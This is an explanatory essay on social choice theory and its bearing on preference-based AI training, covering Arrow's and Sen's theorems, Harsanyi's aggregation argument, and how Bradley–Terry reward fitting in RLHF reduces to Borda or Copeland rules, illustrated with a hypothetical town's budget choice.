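Independence requires the rule to compare budgets two at a time, using only each resident's utilities for those two budgets. Ana's utilities for the roads and the library are 9 and 5. Without comparability, we may multiply her utilities by any positive number and add any constant, which lets us turn 9 and 5 into any other two numbers in the same order, such as 5.01 and 5. We can do this separately for each resident, and the rule must give the same answer every time. It can therefore use only the order of each resident's two utilities, so Arrow's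 theorem applies again.

Ana's cardinal utilities contain more information than her ranking. For example, her gain from the buses to the library equals her gain from the library to the roads. But that comparison involves three budgets, and independence requires the rule to rank any two budgets without using information about a third. A designer who keeps the other conditions must therefore either give up independence or compare Ana's gains and levels with other people's.

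### What each kind of comparison permits

In the 1970s Sen, Claude d'Aspremont, Louis Gevers and Kevin Roberts worked out which rules become possible as more comparisons are meaningful. They listed the changes to the utility numbers that would leave the facts the same, and required the social ranking to stay the same under all of them. Each such list defines an informational basis. The table shows which rules each basis allows if a rule must also respect unanimity and treat everyone alike.

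| What is meaningful | Example | Rules it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's ranking | Ana prefers the roads to the library | None |
| Gaps within each person | Ana's two gains are equal | None |
| Levels between people | Under the roads, Ana is better off than Ben | Minimum, maximum, median or any other fixed position |
| Gaps between people | Ana's gain from the roads exceeds Ben's loss | Sum |
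| Levels and gaps between people | Both of the last two claims | All of these and some mixtures of them |
| Levels, gaps and ratios | Under the roads, Ana is three times as well off as Ben | All of these, the product and the other power means |

Ranking budgets by the sum of people's utilities requires a common unit but not a common zero, because adding 5 to all of Ben's utilities adds 5 to every budget's score and leaves the ranking unchanged. Ranking them by the lowest utility only requires comparable levels, without a common unit. For example, if no utilities are negative and we square them all, the person who was worst off is still worst off.

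Most power means need more than either. Suppose the town uses the harmonic mean (q = −1), which favoured the library, and a survey firm relabels the 0–10 scale as 10–20, raising every resident's answers by 10. The harmonic mean is now about 15.3 for the roads and 15.0 for the library, so the roads win. A town that uses this formula has to know what a utility of zero means as well as how big a point is.

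### Correcting the list of permitted formulas

Berdoz and Wattenhofer rely on these results when they say that the power mean covers every reasonable welfare function. Their appendix misstates how the invariance conditions relate and has a more important omission.

The appendix has a chain of implications backwards. According to the appendix, a rule that meets the invariance condition for ratio scales also meets the one for fully comparable cardinal utilities, and so on down to the one for bare rankings. The implications should run the other way, because a rule that stays the same under every change that preserves rankings also stays the same under the smaller set of changes that preserve gaps or ratios. Blackorby and Bossert state the implication from rankings to cardinal utilities in this direction. The appendix's own table of permitted functions also contradicts the chain. In the table,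 the sum meets the condition for full comparability. If the chain were right, the sum would also meet the condition for no comparability, where the table lists an impossibility. The chain makes sense as a ranking of bases by how much information they contain, which may explain the mistake.

The omission concerns fully comparable cardinal utilities, for which the appendix allows only the sum, the minimum and the maximum. The median also meets all five of Berdoz and Wattenhofer's conditions, and it scores each of the town's budgets 5. A rule that multiplies average utility by one minus the Gini coefficient meets them too. It gives the roads 4.33, the library 4.56 and the buses 2.89.

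We can exclude such rules by also requiring separability, which means that people who are equally well off under two options shouldn't affect how those options rank. Suppose a fourth resident, Dev, gets the same utility from the roads as from the library. Under the Gini rule, the library wins if Dev's utility is 0 and the roads win if it is 10. Separability rules this out because Dev has no stake in the choice. Strictly speaking, ranking options by their minimum utility also violates separability, because the two budgets tie if Dev is worst off under both, however the others fare. A variant called leximin satisfies separability by breaking such ties in favour of the next-worst-off person, and Berdoz and Wattenhofer's framework allows this kind of tie-breaking.

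They mention only "small technical assumptions", but separability is a substantial moral claim. Someone who cares about inequality may well think that Dev's position matters to whether the others should have more. The benchmark described earlier, which scored language models by efficiency and equality, used the Gini coefficient, which makes Dev's position matter in this way. The guarantee for their planner still holds for any finite q, but a town that wants a Gini-based formula can't rely on it.

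Nebel has a deeper objection to the method. If every utility in the table doubles, it could mean that everyone is twice as well off or that someone has halved the size of a point. The invariance conditions require the same ranking in both cases, but only the second is a mere change of units, so facts about measurement can't by themselves justify the requirement. Nebel would describe wellbeing directly, without numbers, and thinks one may reasonably reject the principle behind the conditions. He seems right that they rule out too much as moral theory. But a verifier starts with a table of numbers. If two tables describe the same residents equally well but lead to different budgets, the verifier still needs a reason to use one of them.

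### Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities

The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that anyone who accepts some modest conditions about risk has to add utilities. In Greaves's statement of Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, both each person's ranking of lotteries and the social ranking satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. The social ranking must also respect the Pareto principle, so if one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone and better for someone, it is better overall. These conditions imply that the social ranking maximises a weighted sum of people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

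The proof relies mainly on a coin toss between two budgets, which gives each resident an expected utility halfway between their utilities from the two. The social score of the coin toss must also be halfway between the scores of the two budgets. By the Pareto principle, the social score depends only on the residents' utilities. The formula that calculates the score from those utilities therefore takes midpoints to midpoints, so it must be a weighted sum of the utilities, plus perhaps a constant.

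Other formulas can choose an option that everyone likes less than an available alternative. Suppose a town with two residents can build either a playground, near one resident or the other, or a small garden halfway between them. The playground gives the resident who lives near it a utility of 10 and the other 0, while the garden gives each of them 4. Both would rather toss a coin for the playground's location, because that gives each an expected utility of 5. A system that maximises the expected minimum utility scores the coin toss 0, because one resident gets 0 however the coin lands. It scores the garden 4, so it builds the garden.

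The LessWrong post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies this reasoning to AI. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that an AI system should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.) The post argues that a system built to do anything other than maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities can choose an option that everyone thinks is worse than an alternative, and that this is a decisive reason not to add a separate term for equality.

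Both conditions on society are open to doubt, so that argument is too quick. Greaves notes that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject the Pareto principle for lotteries. They can object that the coin toss is certain to leave one resident with nothing, even though it is fair beforehand. A reader's comment on the post challenges the other condition, that society maximises expected utility. In the comment's example, one agent wants to turn the universe into paperclips, another wants to turn it into staples, and each has a 30% chance of winning a fight. A system that must make neither agent worse off than fighting would has to prefer a coin toss between the two outcomes to either one for certain. But no expected-utility maximiser can prefer a lottery to both of its prizes.

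Even if we accept all of Harsanyi's conditions, they don't determine the weights. Rescaling the residents' rows showed that each of the three budgets maximises a weighted sum for some choice of weights, so a system could satisfy the conditions and choose any of the three. The post recommends that people agree on a way to normalise the utilities and then add them up. In the discussion below it, a reader raises the utility monster, a being that gets far more utility from resources than anyone else does. The author replies that the monster's utilities can be multiplied by a small coefficient. This works, but choosing the coefficient is the interpersonal comparison the theorem was supposed to help with.

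### Whether these utilities measure wellbeing

Sen also objected that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities describe how people choose under risk and do not obviously measure how well people's lives go. The economist John Weymark later developed this objection.

Suppose we could measure wellbeing directly, and everyone's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility turned out to be the square root of their wellbeing, because people are cautious. One policy gives two people wellbeing of 100 and 0, and another gives each of them 36. The first policy produces more total wellbeing (100 against 72), but the second produces a higher sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities (12 against 10). Harsanyi's conditions allow a system to maximise the sum of the square roots, but a classical utilitarian, who wants the most wellbeing in total, would say the system had picked the wrong policy.

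Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, try to close this gap. They start with a classical utilitarian who ranks risk-free outcomes by total wellbeing, and assume that this person can extend the ranking to lotteries while satisfying Harsanyi's conditions. Adding up people's wellbeing and adding up their von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities must then produce the same ranking. If people's wellbeing can vary independently enough, this happens only when each person's utility is a straight-line function of their wellbeing, so it can't be the square root of their wellbeing.

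This is an advance because Fleurbaey and Mongin derive the link that Harsanyi had assumed. A critic can still reject the starting assumption. In the square-root example, a classical utilitarian can't respect both total wellbeing and people's unanimous preferences between lotteries, and might give up the latter. Fleurbaey and Mongin present their result as an answer to Sen rather than a proof of utilitarianism, and they say that it doesn't establish equal weights.

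Greaves answers Sen differently. She argues that before decision theory, nobody had settled what it meant for one gain in well-being to be twice another, so "well-being" didn't refer to one definite quantity. Harsanyi could therefore define it as von Neumann–Morgenstern utility without changing the subject. She calls the dispute a "semantic storm in a teacup". In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark considers another reply, from John Broome and Mathias Risse. He grants that it identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but he doesn't think it settles the matter.

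Greaves may well be right about the word "wellbeing", but applying it to one of the two measures wouldn't settle whether the town should prefer 100 and 0 or 36 and 36. She also accepts that Harsanyi has at most shown that the right formula is a weighted sum, so even his defenders don't tell the verifier which weights to use.

### Where a common scale could come from

The simplest approach is normalisation, which rescales everyone's utilities to have the same range, as in the 0–1 table above, or the same variance, a measure of how spread out the numbers are. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), among others, defend rules of this type. Both methods use only information about each person separately. They avoid Sen's result by giving up independence, since each person's scale depends on all the options on the list.

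Suppose someone adds a fourth budget that closes every service, and all three residents rate it 0. Nobody wants it, but it changes the result:

| Scale | Roads | Library | Buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original points | 17 | 15 | 12 |
| Equal range | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| Equal variance | −0.11 | −0.16 | 0.27 |
| Equal range, fourth budget added | 2.33 | 2.22 | 1.94 |
| Equal variance, fourth budget added | 1.80 | 1.55 | 0.87 |

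Adding the fourth budget changes the result under both methods from the buses to the roads. A council member who wants the roads could therefore bring this about by proposing a budget that everyone hates.

A fixed list of reference outcomes, from an excellent life to a terrible one, would stop that trick, but it would not show that a normalised point represents the same amount of welfare for everyone. Equal ranges imply that everyone has the same amount at stake. If one resident needs the bus to reach dialysis and another slightly prefers it to driving, a range taken from the three budgets could give them the same gain from the bus line. We might accept this as a way of giving people an equal say, but it is wrong as a measurement of those two residents' welfare.

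Harsanyi's other theorem, the impartial observer theorem, is about someone who chooses as if they had an equal chance of being any member of society. An observer with a one-in-three chance of being each of Ana, Ben and Chloe would average their utilities, which gives each person equal weight. To do this, the observer must first decide how being Ana with better roads compares with being Ben with longer library hours.

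Observers may disagree about the scales. One who thinks the table has them right will choose the roads, while one who thinks Ben feels everything twice as strongly as his numbers suggest will choose the library. They may also disagree about risk. John Rawls used a similar thought experiment and concluded that people would protect themselves against the worst position, which leads to ranking options by the minimum utility. Greaves quotes a dialogue by Sen in which a character is asked what his welfare numbers stand for and answers that they reflect his introspection. Most of us probably judge welfare this way, but a verifier has no way to check it.

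We could measure each resident's gain by how many dollars they would pay for it. This puts everyone's gains in the same unit, and the amounts can come from real behaviour. But a dollar matters more to some people than to others.

Suppose the points in the original table are comparable between people, and an extra dollar is worth 0.04 points to Ana, who is poor, and 0.01 points to Ben and Chloe. If the town chooses the roads over the library, Ana gains 4 points, Chloe gains 1, and Ben loses 3. Ana and Chloe would each pay up to $100 to get the roads, and Ben would pay up to $300 to prevent them. The library therefore wins by $300 to $200, although the roads produce more total utility. An economist could correct for this by giving Ana's dollars four times the weight, but would first have to compare Ana's utility with the others' to know that four is the right number.

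People can report their own wellbeing in surveys by rating their satisfaction from 0 to 10. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's planner uses similar ratings and keeps everyone's between the same two bounds, but they warn that shared bounds don't make the ratings comparable.

In the town's table, Ana's ratings span 8 points, Ben's 3 and Chloe's 2. Ana may care more about the budget, or she may use the ends of the scale while Ben and Chloe stay near the middle. Adding up the raw points assumes that the whole difference comes from how much they care, while rescaling each person's ratings to 0–1 assumes that it all comes from how they use the scale.

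A larger survey wouldn't distinguish between these explanations. If older residents tend to avoid high numbers, for instance, asking more of them would give the same misleading average.

One way to correct for this is to describe imaginary people and ask the residents to rate them on the same scale. Someone who places all the imaginary people near the middle probably rates their own life just as cautiously.

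If Ben turns out to use half as much of the scale as Ana and Chloe do, the correction doubles the gaps between his ratings, and the library wins. But the correction is valid only if the residents see the imaginary people's situations in the same way. If Ben gives a mild rating to someone who waits 40 minutes for a bus, he may use the scale cautiously, or he may not mind waiting.

The reports evidently still contain some information about how people feel. People who say they are dissatisfied with their jobs, for example, are more likely to quit. But this doesn't show that one resident's 6 equals another's. Rough comparisons, which economists study as partial comparability, can be enough in easy cases. Hardly anyone doubts that a resident who loses her home loses more than one who waits longer for a library book. Comparing the town's budgets is harder because modest changes of scale reverse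 the result.

### What Arrow's theorem means for RLHF

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applies theorems of Arrow and Sen to RLHF, which trains language models on people's comparisons of responses. Mishra concludes from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule can align a system democratically, and from Sen's that universal alignment through RLHF is impossible.

In Mishra's example of conflicting rules, 30% of the people giving feedback rank response 1 first, then 2, then 3. Another 45% rank them 2, 3, 1, and the remaining 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. Response 2 wins if only first choices count. Response 1 wins with 55% if response 3, which has the fewest first choices, is dropped and its supporters' votes move to their next choice. (Mishra's text swaps these two winners.) In pairwise comparisons, majorities prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1, which is the same kind of circle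 as in the example of the town's budgets.

Arrow's theorem shows that a developer who uses only rankings has to give up one of the conditions. It doesn't show that all the available rules are equally bad, or that a developer must appoint a dictator. RLHF can give up independence, for example, as the Borda rule does. Mishra advises developers to publish the rule they use. This is sensible whatever one thinks of the theorem, because two companies with the same feedback could otherwise train different systems without anyone knowing why.

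The usual reply is that Arrow's theorem assumes ordinal information. Berdoz and Wattenhofer call this assumption "often hidden" and note that richer information makes acceptable rules possible. This answers anyone who thinks Arrow proved social welfare incoherent, but it helps RLHF much less, because RLHF doesn't normally collect the richer information. When a person picks one response over another, the pick alone shows which they prefer, but not whether they care more than someone who picked the other. A developer can fit numerical scores to the picks, but putting everyone on one scale adds a comparison between people that nobody has observed.

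Mishra supports the claim that universal alignment is impossible with Sen's 1970 "Paretian liberal" theorem. Sen imagined two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If Prude may decide about his own reading, nobody reading it is better than Prude reading it. If Lewd may do the same, Lewd reading it is better than nobody reading it. But both prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it. These three judgements form a cycle, so no choice can respect both people's rights and their unanimous preference.

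Mishra's version for AI has three outputs: a party is fascist, it is not fascist, or the matter is complicated. From best to worst, person A ranks them "complicated", "fascist", "not fascist", and person B ranks them "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist". On Mishra's account, a liberal would let B's preference decide between "fascist" and "complicated" and between "not fascist" and "complicated". The resulting order is B's ranking. This creates no conflict, because A and B agree only that "complicated" is better than "fascist", and B's ranking preserves that. Sen's theorem also requires at least two people to have rights. His circle would appear if A decided between "fascist" and "complicated" while B decided between "not fascist" and "complicated", and if B preferred "fascist" to "not fascist" and "not fascist" to "complicated".

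The theorem is valid, and the reply about ordinal information does not refute it. Even if we could measure exactly how much more Lewd cares than Prude, the two rights and the unanimous preference would still conflict. The theorem rules out a method that handles every possible set of preferences, so a particular group of users may never run into the problem. The conflict also depends on counting what each person wants the other to read. A developer could avoid it by letting each user decide about their own conversations and ignoring everyone else's wishes about them, but this would leave out some of the preferences that people have.

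## Which collective choice rule preference training applies

RLHF gives each response one score for everybody, so the formula for fitting the scores also determines whose choices prevail. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the broader point that every objective for learning from preferences defines a collective decision rule, whether or not anyone writes the rule down. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), developers train the language model on the comparisons themselves, without a reward model, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the same problem returns because DPO also has no theory of whose preferences count.

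### How a Bradley–Terry fit counts wins

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the standard method, fitting a Bradley–Terry model, ranks responses by their Borda scores under ideal conditions. An option's Borda score is the number of times it beats another option, counted over all voters and all the other options. The ideal conditions are that people compare every pair equally often, the data are unlimited, and the model can give each response any score, whatever scores the others have.

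The proof takes four steps.

1. Take two responses, A and B. Let P be the share of people who pick A, and let Q be the share that the model predicts from the two scores. If we raise A's score slightly, the logarithm of the probability of the recorded picks, which the fit maximises, changes at a rate of P − Q per comparison. Raising the score therefore improves the fit if the model underestimates A, and worsens it if the model overestimates A.
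2. A also faces every other response on the list. The total effect of raising its score is the sum of these gaps, which is A's actual wins minus its predicted wins.
3. At the best fit, no small change helps, so the sum is zero. Every response has exactly as many predicted wins as actual wins, and its actual wins are its Borda score.
4. A response with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every opponent, so it has more predicted wins in total. (To give all responses the same opponents, we count each as drawing with itself.) By step 3, it also has more actual wins.

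Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in step 3 to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. If a response wins every comparison, the fit keeps improving as its score rises, so no best score exists. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore add a small penalty for large scores, which still leaves the responses in Borda order. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reproduces the proof without the penalty.

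Suppose the hypothetical town trains its budget system this way, by showing Ana, Ben and Chloe two draft budgets at a time. Their majority preferences form a cycle (X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two votes to one), so each budget wins three of its six individual comparisons and all three get the same score. The fitted model then predicts an even split on every pair, although two-thirds of the residents prefer the roads to the library. No set of scores could represent the cycle, because scores always rank the options or tie them.

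Siththaranjan and colleagues also describe the Borda score person by person. Each person contributes the share of the listed options that they like less than the one being scored. The picks don't show how one person's gain compares with another's, so the fit treats one place on anyone's list as worth the same as one place on anyone else's. In the town's table, moving from the library to the roads is worth 4 points to Ana and 1 point to Chloe, but it counts equally for both because it is one place up on each of their lists.

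### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

Several people often judge the same pair of responses. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent AI developers then keep only the majority's choice and discard the split as noise. A 51–49 vote and a unanimous one become the same label. The fit then ranks responses by how many others each one beats by majority vote, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule.

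Suppose three of a town's five residents rank the roads first, then the library, then the buses, and the other two rank the library first, then the buses, then the roads. If each resident compares every pair, they pick the library 7 times, the roads 6 times and the buses twice, so an ordinary fit to the individual picks ranks the library first. If each pair is instead labeled with the majority's choice, the roads come first because they beat each of the other options three to two.

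Both results are defensible. The Borda rule favours options that nearly everyone finds acceptable, and here nobody ranks the library last. Halpern and colleagues note that critics say it favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. The Copeland result depends on which options majorities prefer, but not on how large those majorities are. A town should choose between the rules deliberately, but in practice an engineer may make the choice while cleaning the data.

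### How a near-copy can decide the result

Someone now adds a fourth draft, Y′, which extends the library's hours by ten minutes less than Y does. All three residents rank Y′ just below Y, and their views of X, Y and Z have not changed.

| | X (roads) | Y (library) | Y′ (near-copy) | Z (buses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda score without Y′ | 3 | 3 | – | 3 |
| Borda score with Y′ | 5 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
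| Fitted reward with Y′ | 0.17 | 0.53 | −0.53 | −0.17 |
| Majority contests won with Y′ | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Adding Y′ breaks the tie and gives the library, Y, the highest reward. Everyone prefers Y to Y′, so Y gains three wins, while X gains two, from Ana and Chloe, and Z gains one, from Chloe. Majority labels don't prevent the problem, since they leave X and Y tied but rank Z below them. Under either kind of label, adding Y′ changes how X, Y and Z rank against each other, which violates Arrow's independence condition.

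The fitted rewards also show that individual predictions can be wrong even when their total is right. The model predicts that Y beats Y′ 74% of the time, X 59% and Z 67%. The true shares are 100%, 33% and 67%, and both sets add up to 2. The model therefore predicts that most people prefer the library to the roads, when only 33% do.

Further training can magnify small differences in reward. In the ideal case, RLHF multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by e^(β × reward) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Developers choose β, which controls how far the model can move from its starting probabilities. If the starting model proposes each of the four budgets a quarter of the time, the trained model will propose Y 39% of the time when β is 1 and 97% when β is 10. Without Y′, the rewards would be equal and training would not change the probabilities.

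If Y′ is so close to Y that residents choose between them at random, X wins instead, with a score of 5 against 4.5 each for Y and Y′ and 4 for Z. The near-copy helps the roads here because it gives them a second opponent that they usually beat. The outcome depends on how many versions of each idea are on the list and on small differences between the versions.

This matters for language models because their responses to a request often repeat a few ideas in different words. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) require that adding a response very similar to an existing one should barely change any of the rewards. They prove that the standard fit fails this requirement, and they fix it by giving each response a weight. They represent responses as points in a space, usually with an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text so that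 similar texts get similar numbers. A response's weight is the share of the space closer to it than to any other response on the list. Near-copies divide a region between them, so together they count about as much as one response would.

Suppose X, Z and the pair of library budgets each occupy a third of the space, with Y and Y′ splitting the pair's third equally. If residents choose between Y and Y′ at random, all four budgets win 50% of their weighted comparisons, so they tie again. If everyone always picks Y over Y′, as in the table, Y wins 58% and still comes first. The theorem excludes this case because it assumes that people choose with some randomness, and that the choice between two responses approaches a coin toss as they become more alike. People who notice and consistently care about a small difference don't fit that assumption.

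The remedy also depends on what counts as similar. Two budgets may share every sentence except one that closes the fire station, and an embedding could place them close together even though residents would consider them very different. The designer must also choose the boundaries of the space, which affect the weights. Halpern and colleagues conclude that, with the weighting, the designer must specify when two responses are close instead of finding duplicates. That may well be easier, but it still requires judging which differences matter to people.

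Procaccia and colleagues tried both fits on the request "Describe Paris". They had GPT-4o mini write the descriptions and play three types of judge, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard fit, romance had the highest average reward in the original data, but after they added near-copies, art did. The weighted fit gave about the same rewards with and without the near-copies. They built the example to show the problem, and they say it doesn't establish how common near-copies are in practice. It does show the problem can occur outside the ideal conditions, since they used neural networks and compared each response only once.

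### Ranking a response below one that everyone likes less

The Borda rule at least respects unanimity. If everyone prefers A to B, then anyone who prefers B to some third option also prefers A to it, so A wins more comparisons. But this guarantee assumes that each response can have any score, and a real reward model can't work that way because it has to score responses that nobody has judged. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual design, in which developers give a language model a small final layer that turns its internal representation of a response into one number. The same parameters produce every score, so changing one score changes others.

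*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies a simple version in which the representation is fixed and the reward is a weighted sum of its features. It proves that even when everyone prefers one response to another, the fitted reward can be lower for the preferred response. An example adapted from the paper's construction shows how.

Suppose responses have two features, detail and warmth. Two-thirds of the judges value both equally, and the other third dislike detail and don't care about warmth. There are three responses:

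| | Detail | Warmth | Utility for the two-thirds | Utility for the one-third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The larger group ranks A first, then B, then C, and the smaller group ranks them in reverse, so every comparison splits two to one. By symmetry, the best-fitting scores rise in equal steps from C to B to A. Detail also rises in equal steps, but warmth doesn't, so the best fit puts all its weight on detail.

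We now add a near-copy of each response. A′ and B′ have 0.01 less detail than the originals, and C′ has 0.01 less detail than C but 0.02 more warmth. Both groups prefer C′ to C. The best fit moves only slightly, to a weight of about 0.46 on detail and 0.02 on warmth, so C′ gets a lower reward than C. A higher weight on warmth could correct this, but it would worsen predictions for the many comparisons among the other responses. Ranking C′ above C improves the fit very little because the two are so similar.

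The weights that cause an error about two nearly identical responses apply to every response, so they can also cause larger errors. A response with one unit more detail than C and two units less warmth would be worse for everybody, yet its reward would be about 0.4 higher. Training a language model to score highly could push it toward such responses.

The result covers a broad family of fitting formulas besides Bradley–Terry. Ge and colleagues also prove that every rule that outputs a weighted-sum reward and uses only the majority's choice on each pair can violate unanimity. They propose a rule that fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the response with the most majority wins among those a weighted sum could place there, and never ranks a response above one that everyone prefers to it. Computing the ranking requires solving only a manageable number of small optimisation problems.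 They stress that their results are theoretical and that they weren't trying to outperform existing methods. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm for weighted-sum rewards that produces fewer unanimity violations than the Bradley–Terry fit on both synthetic and real data.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that making the reward model more flexible does not guarantee unanimity. Unanimity can still fail if the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one layer of ReLU units, any fixed width of at least two, and suitable limits on its parameters. Their counterexamples use enough responses to leave the model no freedom. For polynomials of degree 10, for instance, the counterexample has 112 responses. They conjecture that the result extends to deep networks and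 transformers.

They also found conditions under which a weighted-sum reward always respects unanimity. Subtracting one response's features from another's gives a difference with a direction, such as "more warmth, less detail", and a length. Unanimity holds if the differences cover all directions evenly and have the same length, and at least two judges differ in what they value. Covering the directions evenly does not guarantee unanimity if the lengths vary. In the example, the comparisons among A, B and C cover few directions, and those dominate the fit. Developers could rescale the lengths fairly easily, but covering the directions more evenly might require new data.

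Some developers have responses judged against a short list of written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and then combine the judgements. Hollender and Kraiczy consider the case where each principle is treated as a voter. Unanimity is common in this case, whereas large groups of judges hardly ever all agree. A reward model violates unanimity here if it prefers a response that is less helpful, less honest and more harmful.

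### Choosing by lottery

A lottery can represent a cycle, which scores cannot do. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the options so that no other option or lottery beats it on average. One lottery beats another if, when we draw an option from each, a larger share of people on average prefer the option from the first.

For the town's three budgets, the maximal lottery gives each a probability of one third. Against any fixed budget, the lottery is equally likely to draw that same budget, one that beats it or one that loses to it, so the lottery wins as often as it loses. If the lottery favoured the roads, always choosing the buses would beat it. Adding Y′ doesn't change these probabilities. Y does at least as well as Y′ against every other budget and also beats Y′, so the lottery gives Y′ a probability of zero.

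Adding a near-copy of an option can still change the result when votes are close. Suppose 50.1% of people prefer X to Y, so X wins for certain. Someone then adds a near-copy of Y, and 50.1% prefer the near-copy to X, while 50.1% prefer Y to the near-copy. The three options now form a cycle with equal margins, and X's probability of winning falls from 100% to one third. Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can shift the lottery like this however close they are to the original, although exact copies cannot.

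Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to a language model. Developers use a model that predicts which of any two responses people would prefer, rather than one that scores each response separately. Training is then a game in which two policies respond to the same request, and the one whose response people would more probably prefer wins. Developers seek a policy that no rival beats more than half the time, which is a Nash equilibrium of the game. For one request with a fixed list of responses and no penalty for straying from the starting model, this policy is the maximal lottery. In practice, the list is open-ended, so developers approximate the equilibrium by training the model against opponents generated from its own successive versions.

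This avoids forcing a cycle into a ranking, but a trained model still makes the predictions about pairs, and they can be wrong. A lottery also suits a chatbot, which can give different users different answers to the same question, better than a town, which would have to draw lots for its budget each year. If the points in the table are comparable, the lottery gives the residents an expected total utility of 14.7, compared with 17 from choosing the roads every time. Nobody could know this from the comparisons, because they don't record the points.

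### What a high reward score shows about welfare

If an ordinary fit gives a response a high reward, people have probably picked it often over the alternatives they saw. Sometimes this is good evidence that the response has high average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a sufficient condition for this, which is that people's utilities vary around the average in the same way for every response, and independently across responses. This could roughly hold when people judge summaries of a news article and differ mainly because of random mistakes.

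The condition fails if a response matters far more to some people than to others. In an example from the same paper, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 80% of students have high incomes and each lose 1 point from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 50. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 9.2 points, but students would pick a response that mentions it only a fifth of the time.

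The learned reward can rank options differently from total welfare even when the majority is right about every pair. In the town with five residents, suppose the three who rank the roads first give them 10 points, the library 1 and the buses 0. The other two give the library 2, the buses 1 and the roads 0. The totals are 30 for the roads, 7 for the library and 2 for the buses, and majorities agree with that order on every pair, but the ordinary fit still puts the library first.

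Deployed systems differ greatly from the conditions these theorems assume. Language models can produce an effectively unlimited number of responses, and people compare only a few of them, often just once. Developers often train the internal representation together with the final layer, whereas Ge and colleagues hold it fixed. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* also cites Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig's point that the candidates in an election stay the same, but a language model changes while developers are still collecting data about its responses. The theorems show that the failures can happen but not how often, so they may be rarer or more common in practice than in the constructions.

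A verifier can't assume that a deployed reward model follows the Borda rule, since that result requires ideal data and unrestricted scores. How the model settles disagreements depends on the fitting formula, which responses people compared, how the developer turned their votes into labels, and which scores the network can represent. A developer can at least test for the most obvious failure by counting how often the reward model misorders new pairs on which all the judges agree.

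## What people's comparisons leave unknown about welfare

A reward model could accurately predict people's comparisons and still favour responses with low average utility. Comparisons show which response people prefer but not by how much, and average utility depends on both. The problem would remain even if a developer asked everyone about every pair of responses.

### Identical votes from opposite populations

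Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B, and the other 40% prefer B. Their utilities lie on a common scale from 0 to 1, and for now we assume that everyone always picks the response they prefer. Two very different populations fit this description:

| | Majority's gain from A | Minority's gain from B | Average utility of A minus that of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First population | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = −0.30 |
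| Second population | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 × 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.50 |

B is better on average in the first population, and A in the second. Both populations vote 60–40 for A, however many people take part, so any formula for fitting scores to the votes gives the same result for both and must be wrong about at least one of them.

The developer could still guess. If both populations seem equally likely, A is the better choice, because wrongly choosing B loses 0.50 in welfare and wrongly choosing A loses only 0.30. But that guess depends on a belief about how strongly people feel, and the votes are no evidence for or against that belief.

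### What noisy choices add

People sometimes pick the response they like less, and under the Bradley–Terry model, how often they do so indicates how strong their preference is. Someone who barely prefers A picks B almost half the time, while someone who strongly prefers A rarely does. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, write a person's chance of picking A as 1/(1 + e^(−β × difference)), where the difference is A's utility for that person minus B's. β sets how strongly this difference affects the choice. At β = 0 everyone picks at random, and at a very high β almost everyone picks what they prefer. This β is unrelated to the one that sets the strength of training in RLHF.

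With β = 5, someone whose utilities differ by 0.1 picks the preferred response 62% of the time, and someone whose utilities differ by 0.9 picks it 99% of the time. A then gets 38% of the votes in the first population and 74% in the second. The votes now differ, and in both populations the response with more votes has the higher average utility.

People's picks don't always reveal which option has the higher average utility. Suppose 19.9% of people give A a utility of 1 and B a utility of 0, while the other 80.1% give A 0 and B 0.1. The picks split evenly, although A's average utility is 0.199 and B's is 0.080. If we swap A and B, the picks still split evenly, but B now has the higher average. The developer couldn't tell which of these populations it had asked, however many picks it collected.

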